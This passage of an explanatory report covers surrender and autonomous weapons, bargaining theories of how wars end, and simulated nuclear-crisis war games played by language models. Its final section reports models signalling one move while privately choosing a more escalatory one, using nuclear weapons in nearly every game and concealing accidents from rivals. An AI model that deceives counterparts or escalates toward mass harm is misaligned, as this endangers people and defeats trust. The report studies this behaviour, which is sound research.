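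- **Only units that are firing.** Troops could simply hold their fire until the weapon left, and it couldn't touch enemy troops who were moving into position.
- **Only non-lethal weapons.** Rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with these either.

Sparrow thought armies would have little reason to build autonomous weapons that could attack only one another. That looks too pessimistic now that drones and ground robots are common on the battlefield in Ukraine. He also treats firing as proof that a unit hasn't surrendered, but it proves this only for the soldier who is shooting, and others in the unit may already have their hands up.

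The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The restriction on objects is mainly meant to protect civilians, since a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon, while a tank remains a military target. But a tank's crew can surrender, so this restriction would reduce the surrender problem but not remove it. The ban on targeting people would protect infantry more, but armies would also give up more, because they could no longer send autonomous weapons to clear a trench or a wood.

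Sparrow's preferred remedy is to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. His examples include tanks and submarines, whose crews have fairly distinctive ways to surrender. The United States has already fielded such a weapon, the CAPTOR, a mine that held a torpedo. It targeted only submerged submarines, so it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered.

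Sparrow also includes combat between aircraft, because pilots have no agreed signal for surrender, but including it solves the problem only for the attacker. The remedy as a whole does not help infantry in woods and towns, where surrender is hardest to recognize.

### Surrender beacons and the digital emblem

Armies could signal surrender electronically, so that machines would not have to interpret human behaviour. Sparrow considers a surrender beacon, a device that sends an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Fitting one to every warship, aircraft and armoured vehicle seems feasible, and would also help crews surrender to human enemies. Giving one to every infantryman is less realistic, and he thinks it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would carry them.

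The beacon's price is a smaller drawback than the rule it would require. It would spare designers the task of recognising raised hands only if states also agreed that anyone who hadn't switched on a beacon remained a lawful target. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery had died, could then not surrender to an autonomous weapon. Sparrow considers it arguable whether such a rule would be acceptable, since no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds. Governments that punish surrender could also prevent it by having officers collect their men's beacons before a battle.

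The Red Cross's digital emblem project aims to create an electronic counterpart of the red cross for the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations, so that people carrying out cyber operations can recognise these systems and leave them alone. Like a beacon, the emblem would let software check for a sign that people would otherwise have to see.

The emblem is easier to design well than a surrender beacon, for two reasons. First, a hospital usually stays a hospital for years, so an authority can vouch for it in advance. A soldier who surrenders changes his status in a moment, perhaps under fire, and authentication can prove that his beacon is genuine but not that he is sincere. Second, the emblem adds to existing protection, since a known hospital does not become a lawful target just because it is unmarked, whereas a compulsory beacon would take protection away from everyone without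 one.

States could avoid that by making beacons optional. A beacon would then be one of several sufficient ways to surrender, and weapons would still have to recognise the others. Optional beacons wouldn't reduce designers' work, but they might save a tank crew whose raised hands were hidden by smoke.

### An AI that can only block an attack

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a more modest use of AI, which they call "minimally just". The software would look only for people and objects that nobody may attack, such as a marked hospital or a soldier giving a basic sign of surrender, and would block the attack if it found one, even if a human had ordered it. It would not choose targets or make the full legal and moral judgement required of what they call a "maximally just" AI.

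The blocker's mistakes seldom leave a surrendering soldier worse off than he would be without it. In the earlier example of 1,000 encounters, adding the detector at its middle setting to a weapon that would otherwise attack everyone would save 19 of the 20 people surrendering, but it would also block about 20 lawful attacks. The blocker can also be fitted to remotely operated weapons, where it might stop a crew acting on anger or bad advice.

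The blocker has other drawbacks besides the lost attacks. Enemies can fake the signals, and commanders will probably demand an emergency override, which an angry crew could also use. Crews may look less carefully once they believe the software will detect anyone who is protected, and then the people it misses are worse off than they would be without it. The blocker also can't make an unlawful autonomous weapon lawful. It may fail to detect a wounded man in a ditch because he doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

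### The UN negotiations

Governments have discussed several of these remedies under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) expressly prohibits attacks on civilians but does not mention surrender, quarter or people *hors de combat*. Soldiers who surrender come under its general clauses, which ban weapons that can't be used in compliance with the laws of war and require users to follow those laws. The draft does not settle the dispute about quarter, because a weapon that can't recognise surrender is banned under the wide reading of the quarter rule but may be allowed under the narrow one.

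Its practical measures would help more. States should limit what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should also make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. These measures would limit what a weapon can do without human control, whatever the drafters thought about surrender.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the next draft, from July. The ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted the kinds of objects autonomous weapons could attack. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could attack people without a significant risk to people who were wounded or surrendering, including possible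 denial of quarter.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the agreement of 128 states. The report's elements are not binding. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the definition distinguishes a category of targets, within which the system itself chooses what to attack, from a specific group that the attackers have already picked out, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a category stays within the definition. This distinction is close to Sparrow's, since the hunter chooses within a category, while the torpedo's crew have already picked the ship.

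Some governments were unhappy with what the group had given up for consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama regretted the loss of elements that would have protected victims of war and would have explained how to apply human control in practice.

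The main states were far apart at the same meeting. Russia argued that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep human control. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions. The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also favoured further deliberation, and warned against stigmatising the technology. China supported developing rules within the convention, through a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support. France was open to negotiating an instrument but willing to settle for less. Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama wanted negotiations to begin. Turkey had told the experts a week earlier that their work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

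The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By November, around 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short time, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. On 21 November, the conference agreed to further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the agreement contains no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

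Because the members decide by consensus, any of the states opposed to a binding ban on weapons that target people can block it, so this forum seems unlikely to produce one by the end of 2028. Willing states could write their own treaty, as they did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but several governments, including Russia, India and South Africa, have argued against moving the talks elsewhere. A separate treaty would also not bind the states that refused to join, which would probably include some of those whose armies are most likely to use the weapons.

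## How states concede, and why some cannot

Rules on autonomous weapons can protect soldiers who surrender individually, but a war ends only when a whole state, or what is left of it, agrees to stop. Many political scientists treat that decision as part of a bargain in which two sides want the same thing and each fights to get better terms than it could get by talking. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2003) describes the start, conduct and end of a war as a single bargaining process. On this view, a losing state, much like a surrendering soldier, concedes because it expects to do better that way than by fighting on.

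### The bargaining range

In the standard version of the model, from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The whole prize has a value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side bears a cost whether it wins or loses. Fearon measures these costs as a share of the prize's value, so a cost of 0.10 means that A would give up a tenth of the territory to avoid the war.

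Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60 to A and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.60, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.15, so A must get less than 0.85. The splits that give A between 0.60 and 0.85, which both sides prefer to fighting, are the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are each side's costs. Its width is the sum of those costs, here 0.25, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting.

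The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible. Fearon doubts that this matters much, since states can compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the prize is indivisible, both sides would prefer some agreements to war, and that the difficulty is making them keep one.

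If there is always a deal better than fighting, it is puzzling that states fight at all, and even more puzzling that they keep fighting once one is clearly losing. Fearon gives two main reasons. The sides may disagree about who is stronger, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### Disagreement about strength

Suppose A still thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, but B puts A's chance at only 0.4. B then thinks fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so it will give A at most 0.55. A will not take less than 0.60, so they fight. If B loses some battles and raises its estimate of A's chance to 0.5, it will give A up to 0.65. Any deal that gives A between 0.60 and 0.65 now suits both, and the war can end. With these costs of fighting, the two sides can disagree about A's chance by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal.

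Two states can't simply share what they know before a war, because each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew much more about how good its own army was, but it couldn't use this knowledge to get better terms. The Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

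Battles are harder to fake. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) summarises Branislav Slantchev's argument that fighting and wartime diplomacy gradually bring the two sides' expectations close enough for a settlement.

Asking for terms also gives information away. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) models a government that doesn't know whether the rebels it faces are weak or too strong to defeat. Weak rebels might like a modest offer, but accepting it would reveal their weakness, and the government could then cut the offer. To make up for this, they would want a large payment at the start, but strong rebels would accept that payment too and then go back to war. So the government makes no serious offer for a while. It fights to see whether the rebels collapse and, only if they survive, offers terms that both kinds would accept. This may be why some wars go on for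 months or years without a serious offer from either side.

Disagreement explains very long wars less convincingly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the enemies usually knew each other well. Powell adds that learning about an enemy can also make war more likely. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight because it had grown more certain of what Hitler wanted.

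### When the loser can't trust the winner

Now suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.7. They settle on 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is well inside the range, and B has to disarm as part of the deal. Disarming raises A's chance of winning any new war to 0.95. A new war would then be worth 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 to B, which is worse than having nothing, so A can demand everything and B will have to give in. B expects this, so it fights on, which is worth 0.15, rather than disarm and end up with nothing. Both sides would have preferred the original deal.

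In a commitment problem like this one, a deal both sides would like fails because one of them could not be held to it later. This can happen even when no one is misinformed and A makes the offer sincerely. Fearon points out that a state losing strength may fear the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

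According to Powell, war is certain if both sides care enough about the future and the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. The example is on the borderline, because disarmament raises what A could get by force from 0.60 to 0.85, a shift of 0.25, and peace also saves 0.25. B fights because A, once stronger, can dictate terms. If an outside power held A to 0.85, B would get 0.15, exactly as much as from fighting. If disarming raised A's chance of winning to 0.97, A could get 0.87 by force, and B would do better to fight even if an outside power set the terms.

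The speed of the shift also matters. In Powell's model, territory is a source of military strength. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight, and the stronger one takes a little more each time. War breaks out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large enough jump in the balance. The jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 0.25.

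Handing over all its weapons in a day is a jump of this kind, so a beaten state may find it easier to disarm in stages. But disarming in stages only removes the reason to fight, and the winner may still take a little more at each stage.

### Why peace may be possible only at certain points

By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. This is puzzling because a state that couldn't trust its opponent to keep a deal at the start of a war has no obvious reason to trust it later. Their explanation is that war destroys some of what there is to take, which leaves less to gain from breaking a deal.

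In their model, two sides fight a series of battles and can agree before each one on how to divide what they are fighting over. Either side can then break the agreement with a surprise attack. Peace holds only if an attack would lead to enough further fighting that it isn't worth it for the attacker. But both sides know they would make peace at the next opportunity, so neither can credibly threaten to fight beyond that point.

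In one worked example, two sides fight over a prize worth 12 units, and each starts with 30 units of resources. Each battle uses up one unit of each side's resources and carries an 18 per cent chance that one side collapses. Peace first becomes possible in round 13, and after that only in rounds 20, 24, 27 and 29. A side that attacked in round 12 would expect peace in the next round, so it would face too little further fighting to be deterred. In round 13 the next opportunity for peace is seven rounds away, which is enough to deter both sides. By then they have used up 24 of the original 72 units, counting the prize. If they split the rest evenly, each gets 24, so either would have done better to hand over the prize on the first day and keep its 30.

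These figures are illustrative and don't closely resemble real wars. Both sides get through the first 12 battles only about 9 per cent of the time (0.82 to the power of 12), so most of these wars would end in collapse. Fearon objects that the model relies on strong assumptions about how much a surprise attack can achieve and doesn't allow for learning. Still, the model shows that rational enemies who miss one chance for peace may have to wait a long time for the next.

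*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that two sides may fight even if they know everything about each other and gain nothing from the fighting itself. Neither side makes a reasonable offer because each expects the other to respond by insisting on the worst terms the side making the offer could be forced to accept. Slantchev also separates a state's ability to endure harm from its ability to inflict it. A state that can endure a great deal of bombing but can't hurt its enemy has little to bargain with.

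### What a beaten state can still trade

Paul Kecskemeti, of the RAND Corporation, studied the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. *Strategic Surrender* (Amrine, 1958), a review of his book of the same name, reports his central idea that in a surrender, winner and loser agree to skip the last round of fighting. The winner would also lose men in that round, so even a badly beaten state has something to bargain with. When France surrendered in 1940, it kept part of its sovereignty, and Germany avoided a slow final campaign.

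Italy fits the argument well. The king dismissed Mussolini in July 1943, and the new prime minister, Marshal Badoglio, tried to get Italy out of the war. The Allies had publicly demanded unconditional surrender, but they also wanted Italian forces to help fight Germany. The king and the government stayed in power, and Italy became a "cobelligerent" on the Allied side.

Italy's soldiers fared less well. General Eisenhower had to wait for Washington and London to agree on each step, and wished for the days of sailing ships, when he could have settled things himself. When he announced the armistice with the Allies on 8 September, the army of Italy's former ally, Germany, was still in the country and most Italian units had no clear orders. The Germans disarmed and imprisoned hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers.

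Germany had far less to offer in 1945, and its surrender was the only one of the four that Kecskemeti considered truly unconditional. But Admiral Karl Dönitz, who succeeded Hitler, still had some control over the timing. His forces fought on against the Russians while giving up readily to the British and Americans, and Kecskemeti estimates that two and a half to three million German soldiers and civilians escaped westwards. The war in Europe ended in six separate surrender ceremonies, according to Military Times' *WWII book explores why there wasn't just one V-E Day* (2025). The Allies never agreed to separate surrenders in the east and west, so Dönitz was stalling more than bargaining. This supports Kecskemeti's point that the loser still had some power, but not his point that the winner gave something in return for the surrender.

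Japan's army planned one last battle, known as *ketsu-go*, to inflict so many casualties that the Americans would relax their demand for unconditional surrender, according to The Japan Times (2016). In the model, the army was trying to raise A's cost. If that cost rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the least A would accept would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo wanted to protect the emperor's position through diplomacy before any invasion. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *How wars end*, reports that army units were depleted and that the navy had lost almost all its major ships helped turn Emperor Hirohito against the last battle.

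The Japanese had also watched Italy closely. American Heritage describes their hope for a "Badoglio" solution, in which the monarch and the government would survive. They got part of it. The American reply put the emperor under the authority of the Allied commander and left the form of government to the Japanese people, which was vaguer than the reassurance Strachan (2026) describes in *How do wars end*, that the emperor would not be removed. But he did stay, and Shuster and Shimodaira (2020) call their study of the episode *Conditional Surrender*. He was useful to the Americans because his order could stop armies scattered across Asia.

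Kecskemeti thought a better surrender policy might have ended the war with Japan much earlier, and that the atomic bombs changed nobody's point of view. Amrine considered the claim about the bombs overstated. It is hard to defend, since the bombs and the Soviet attack all came within four days and Japan offered to surrender the next day.

### The demand for unconditional surrender

Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the demand for unconditional surrender at Casablanca in January 1943. Strachan says they did so to placate Stalin, who wanted a second front in Europe that year. Fearon says they did so largely because the Allies thought no deal with Hitler could be enforced. Both may be right, since a promise to accept nothing less than total defeat also assured Stalin that his allies would not make a separate peace.

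A demand for unconditional surrender removes the winner's commitment problem, because nobody has to trust an enemy who is disarmed and occupied. But it makes the loser's problem as bad as it can be, since the loser has to trust the winner with everything. Kecskemeti also objected that if the winner refuses to deal with the enemy's rulers and waits for them to fall, there may be nobody left with the authority to surrender. The Allies avoided this by dealing with Badoglio, Dönitz and the Japanese emperor after all. Strachan concludes that even wars fought for unconditional surrender end in negotiation.

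### Leaders who fear punishment

Conceding can benefit a state but get its leader killed. In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War, Hein Goemans argued that leaders' willingness to concede depends largely on what would happen to them after a modest defeat. A democratic leader usually loses only office. A harsh dictator can often crush the opposition and stay in power. The leaders in between, like those of imperial Germany, have repressed enough people to make enemies but not enough to be safe. They may face exile, prison or death after a small defeat as well as a large one, so they have little reason to settle for a small one. Goemans found that Germany's leaders raised their war aims as their prospects got worse.

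In the running example, B has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If B's leader expects to be killed unless B wins, he has a 30 per cent chance of surviving by fighting on and none by conceding, so he will reject even a generous offer. Powell describes a milder version, in which a ruling faction chooses war because winning would help it stay in power, although the state as a whole would do better to settle.

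No offer would have persuaded Hitler to surrender. In March 1945 he told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that if the war was lost the nation would perish too, and that it was better to destroy even what Germans would need to survive. Germany surrendered a week after his death. Other leaders might surrender in exchange for exile or a promise not to prosecute them, but they would have to believe the promise, and their victims may reasonably object to it.

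### What a loser needs, and what machines would change

These cases and models suggest that a state can concede if it has:

1. someone with the authority to yield;
2. a channel to the enemy;
3. something left to save, and something to trade for it;
4. terms it can believe;
5. forces that will obey an order to stop.

No largely automated army has lost a war, so any account of how machines would affect a state's ability to concede has to rely on models of war and on older wars.

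Authority to concede is often divided. Strachan notes that a government, its army and its people may be ready to stop fighting at different times. The French fought on in 1870 after Napoleon III was beaten at Sedan. In 1918 the German government sought terms while its army disputed that it had lost. Automated forces have no pride that would make them refuse an order to stop, so a government's decision to concede is more likely to hold. But they also put no pressure on the government to concede. Surrender tends to spread among soldiers, and mass surrender shows a government that it is losing and leaves it with fewer troops. Machines don't desert, so a government could keep fighting until it ran out of them. An enemy able to find and kill leaders very precisely could also leave nobody to sign a surrender, which is a new form of Kecskemeti's objection.

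A channel to the enemy can fail even when both governments want to talk. Japan tried to reach the Allies through Moscow, unaware that Stalin had agreed in February 1945 to attack Japan. Automated forces could destroy a great deal while diplomats arranged a meeting, and a convincing fake video of a president conceding would make real offers harder to believe. A secure line agreed in peacetime would help with both problems, but politicians dislike preparing for defeat. In 1958, false rumours that Kecskemeti's book discussed an American surrender caused an uproar in Washington, and Military Wiki says that Congress responded by banning public spending on studies of surrender.

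Machines probably affect the third item most. If they do most of the fighting, the loser may have more left to save, because its people and cities are less damaged, but it also has less to trade. Suppose machines cut A's cost from 0.10 to 0.02 and nothing else changes. A will no longer accept less than 0.68, so the range shrinks to 0.68–0.85, eliminating the deals that were best for B. If B's cost also falls to 0.02, hardly any range is left.

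| A's cost | B's cost | Share for A that both prefer to war | Disagreement about A's chances that still allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60–0.85 | up to 25 points |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.68–0.85 | up to 17 points |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68–0.72 | up to 4 points |

A narrow range makes deals easier to miss, but it doesn't cause a war by itself, since two well-informed sides could still settle inside it. Fearon also shows that if A doesn't know what war would cost B, A will always run some risk of war once its own cost is low enough. Suppose A makes a single final demand and knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.30, with every value equally likely. If A's own cost is 0.10, its best demand is 0.80, and B fights one time in three. If A's cost falls to 0.02, its best demand rises to 0.84, and B fights 47 per cent of the time.

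A last battle like *ketsu-go* would also be much less useful against an enemy that loses only cheap machines. A state in Japan's position might instead threaten something its enemy does mind losing, such as the people in its cities. If Slantchev is right that bargaining power comes from being able to hurt the enemy, protecting a side's soldiers could put its civilians in more danger.

Automation could make terms harder or easier to believe. If a winner can patrol a disarmed country with drones at almost no cost, the loser has more reason to fear what happens after it disarms. The winner may worry that the loser will build new drones from civilian parts within weeks, and so may demand tighter control, which makes the shift in power even larger. But sensors could also check each stage of a gradual disarmament without putting inspectors at risk, which might make disarming in small steps practical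 where it wasn't before.

### Forces that cannot be recalled

Orders to stop have often arrived late. In 427 BC, the Athenians voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled against them, and changed their minds the next day. Strachan recounts that a second ship arrived just in time to stop the killing. Thucydides adds that the crew of the first ship disliked their errand and so had not hurried, a reluctance that would not have delayed a missile.

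Some forces kept fighting because they didn't believe the news. In June 1865, more than two months after Lee's surrender, the Confederate warship *Shenandoah* was still capturing American whalers in the Bering Sea. Her captain had seen newspaper reports of the surrender, but stopped only in August, when a British ship confirmed that the war was over. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets about Japan's surrender as enemy tricks and held out until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. An autonomous weapon built to ignore forged orders could also keep fighting after a surrender if its owner lost the authentication codes, or if the only person able to send them was dead.

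Sea mines are the closest precedent, because a mine cannot receive orders. In June 1948, three years after the war in Europe ended, a leftover mine sank the Danish ferry *Kjøbenhavn* and killed almost fifty people. The Allies had kept thousands of German sailors in service after the surrender to sweep mines. The states that laid mines knew roughly where the mines were. Sparrow's hunting submarine, which might attack shipping months after its launch, would be much harder to find.

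Suppose a state that surrenders has 100 weapons it cannot contact, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something on any given day. The chance of at least one attack on the first day of the ceasefire is 63 per cent. The winner may well take such an attack for treachery and start the war again. The loser could reduce this danger by telling the winner in advance how many weapons are still active, where they are and when they will switch themselves off. But those weapons may be the last thing the loser has to bargain with, and once it reveals where they are, the winner can destroy them and change the terms.

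Some governments have arranged for their forces to act without them. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, once leaders had activated it in a crisis, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. All three arrangements deter an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leaders. But a government that has surrendered and stopped transmitting may look to its own forces much like one that has been destroyed.

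Forces of this kind could, in theory, make it easier to end a war. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example, peace cannot come until round 13 because neither side can credibly threaten to fight to the end. If both could, they could settle in round 6. The chance that both survive until round 6 is 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for round 13. A loser that kept a force certain to retaliate if the winner broke the terms would have less need to trust the winner. But a false alarm could cause that force to restart a war that both governments had ended.

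A state with an autonomous force has to decide whose order will switch it off. If the force accepts that order from a captured president, an enemy can disarm it by capturing the president, but if it doesn't, a captured president can't surrender it.

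## Whether AI agents concede in war games and board games

Researchers have begun to have AI agents play governments that are losing a war. In the best-known attempt, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the agents bluffed, threatened and used nuclear weapons, but never conceded anything, even when they were losing badly.

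### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne used three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

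Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose one of 30 actions, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each action had a number for how escalatory it was, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

| Type of action | Options | Hidden value | Range |
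|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender with reparations, up to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| Conventional | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protests, up to all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signalling, up to a tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | A strike on a homeland base, up to a final warning |
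| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The models' actions often differed from their signals. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually escalated further than it had signalled.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The models threatened strategic strikes in 76 per cent of games. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a simulated accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice to that level. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives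 95 per cent, but that figure counts the games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling.

In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight de-escalatory options. The mildest action they took was to return to the start line, which they did 45 times.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, which include mere signalling. For actual nuclear use, the figure is 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in his appendix. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), his essay for general readers, wrongly gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical use. In all these figures, de-escalating means choosing a less violent action, not giving anything up.

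The result was zero in 650 choices, but choices within a game depend heavily on one another. Counting each side in each game once gives zero out of 42, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

### What yielding would have cost

Payne offers two possible explanations. Training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A third possible explanation is that, under the game's rules, a loser had almost nothing to gain by yielding.

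Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions' hidden values. Suppose a rival launches a full-scale conventional assault (80). A side that matches it loses no ground. Returning to the start line (0) leaves a gap of 80, and a limited withdrawal (−38) leaves a gap of 118. Conceding therefore made a side lose ground faster unless its rival also eased off. A lead of five points won the game outright, and complete surrender ended it. The loser got no credit for lives saved or for keeping part of the territory, so there was no deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting on.

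Fighting on also worked fairly often. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and eight ended in a comeback. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points down on turn 5, threatened a strategic strike on turn 7 and won. Conceding on turn 5 would have been a mistake for a player that cares only about winning.

The prompts also discouraged conceding. In the alliance scenario, Payne told the models that backing down would make their allies defect. In the contest over minerals, the winner took everything. In the regime survival scenario, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, which put the model in much the same position as the leaders Goemans studied. None of the scenarios described an enemy who might offer tolerable terms.

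Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. On the last turn of one game it was behind, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a different game. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games between AI agents ended in war, but all of them did when the game had a known length of exactly ten periods. Deadlines can't fully explain why no model conceded in Payne's games, though, because none conceded in his nine open-ended games either.

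Accidents probably made it harder for the models to trust each other. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 games. No model told its rival about one, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so, and rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. But the risk of an accident also gave the models a reason to yield, since the de-escalatory options didn't carry it.

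These reasons explain the lack of surrenders better than the lack of even token concessions. The smallest concession was five points below the start line on a scale that ran to 1,000, so a model would have given up very little more by choosing it. The wording may have put the models off, because they saw only descriptions and several scenarios had warned them against backing down. Rerunning the games with neutral descriptions, or with some reward for yielding, would help settle this.

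### What the models wrote about losing

The models' written reasoning often echoes the prompts. In one scenario, Payne told the model playing a declining power that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world. In that role, Claude wrote that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". In the minerals game, Gemini threatened to destroy its rival's cities and added that "we either win together or perish together". Such passages are weak evidence that the models would refuse to lose in a scenario that described defeat differently.

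GPT-5.2 was less stubborn than the headline result suggests. In the open-ended games it recognised that it was losing, wrote about keeping nuclear risks contained, and gave up territory rather than escalate, but it never chose an action that signalled this. Payne's essay says that losing models "escalated or died trying", which doesn't describe this behaviour very well. GPT-5.2 also issued 241 conditional threats over the tournament, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to back them up. A rival would have had trouble recognising any of this as a concession.

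GPT-5.2's rivals took advantage of its restraint. Claude concluded that it was a habitual bluffer and pressed harder. In another game, Claude opened by returning to the start line, Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then gradually out-escalated Gemini and won. This is as close as the tournament comes to showing how a model treats an opponent that yields. Nobody conceded, so the tournament can't show what would have happened to a side that did. Even a complete surrender wouldn't have shown this, because it would have ended the game.

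No one seems to have directly replicated the King's College results yet. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay argues that they give only limited insight into how real wars escalate. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and required the model to weigh escalation against restraint. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Keay gives no counts in the article and doesn't say whether either side made concessions. Still, Keay's results suggest that how a simulated war ends depends a lot on how the simulation is set up.

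Another reason for caution is that models often answer the same question differently. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question about nuclear crises five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. Individual games in Payne's tournament might well go differently if rerun, though random variation can hardly explain why the models never used eight of the options. The benchmark can't show whether models concede, because the mildest answer its escalation questions offered was to not escalate. Jensen and colleagues also describe two war game studies from 2024, which found that the models of that time tended to escalate.

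### Agents that did concede

Language models sometimes concede when the rules reward it. In *Age of LLM*, a strategy game on a small grid, two models each try to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A win scores three points, a defeat scores nothing, and an agreed peace gives each side one point. A model can also send its rival an ultimatum to surrender, and the rival gets half a point if it accepts.

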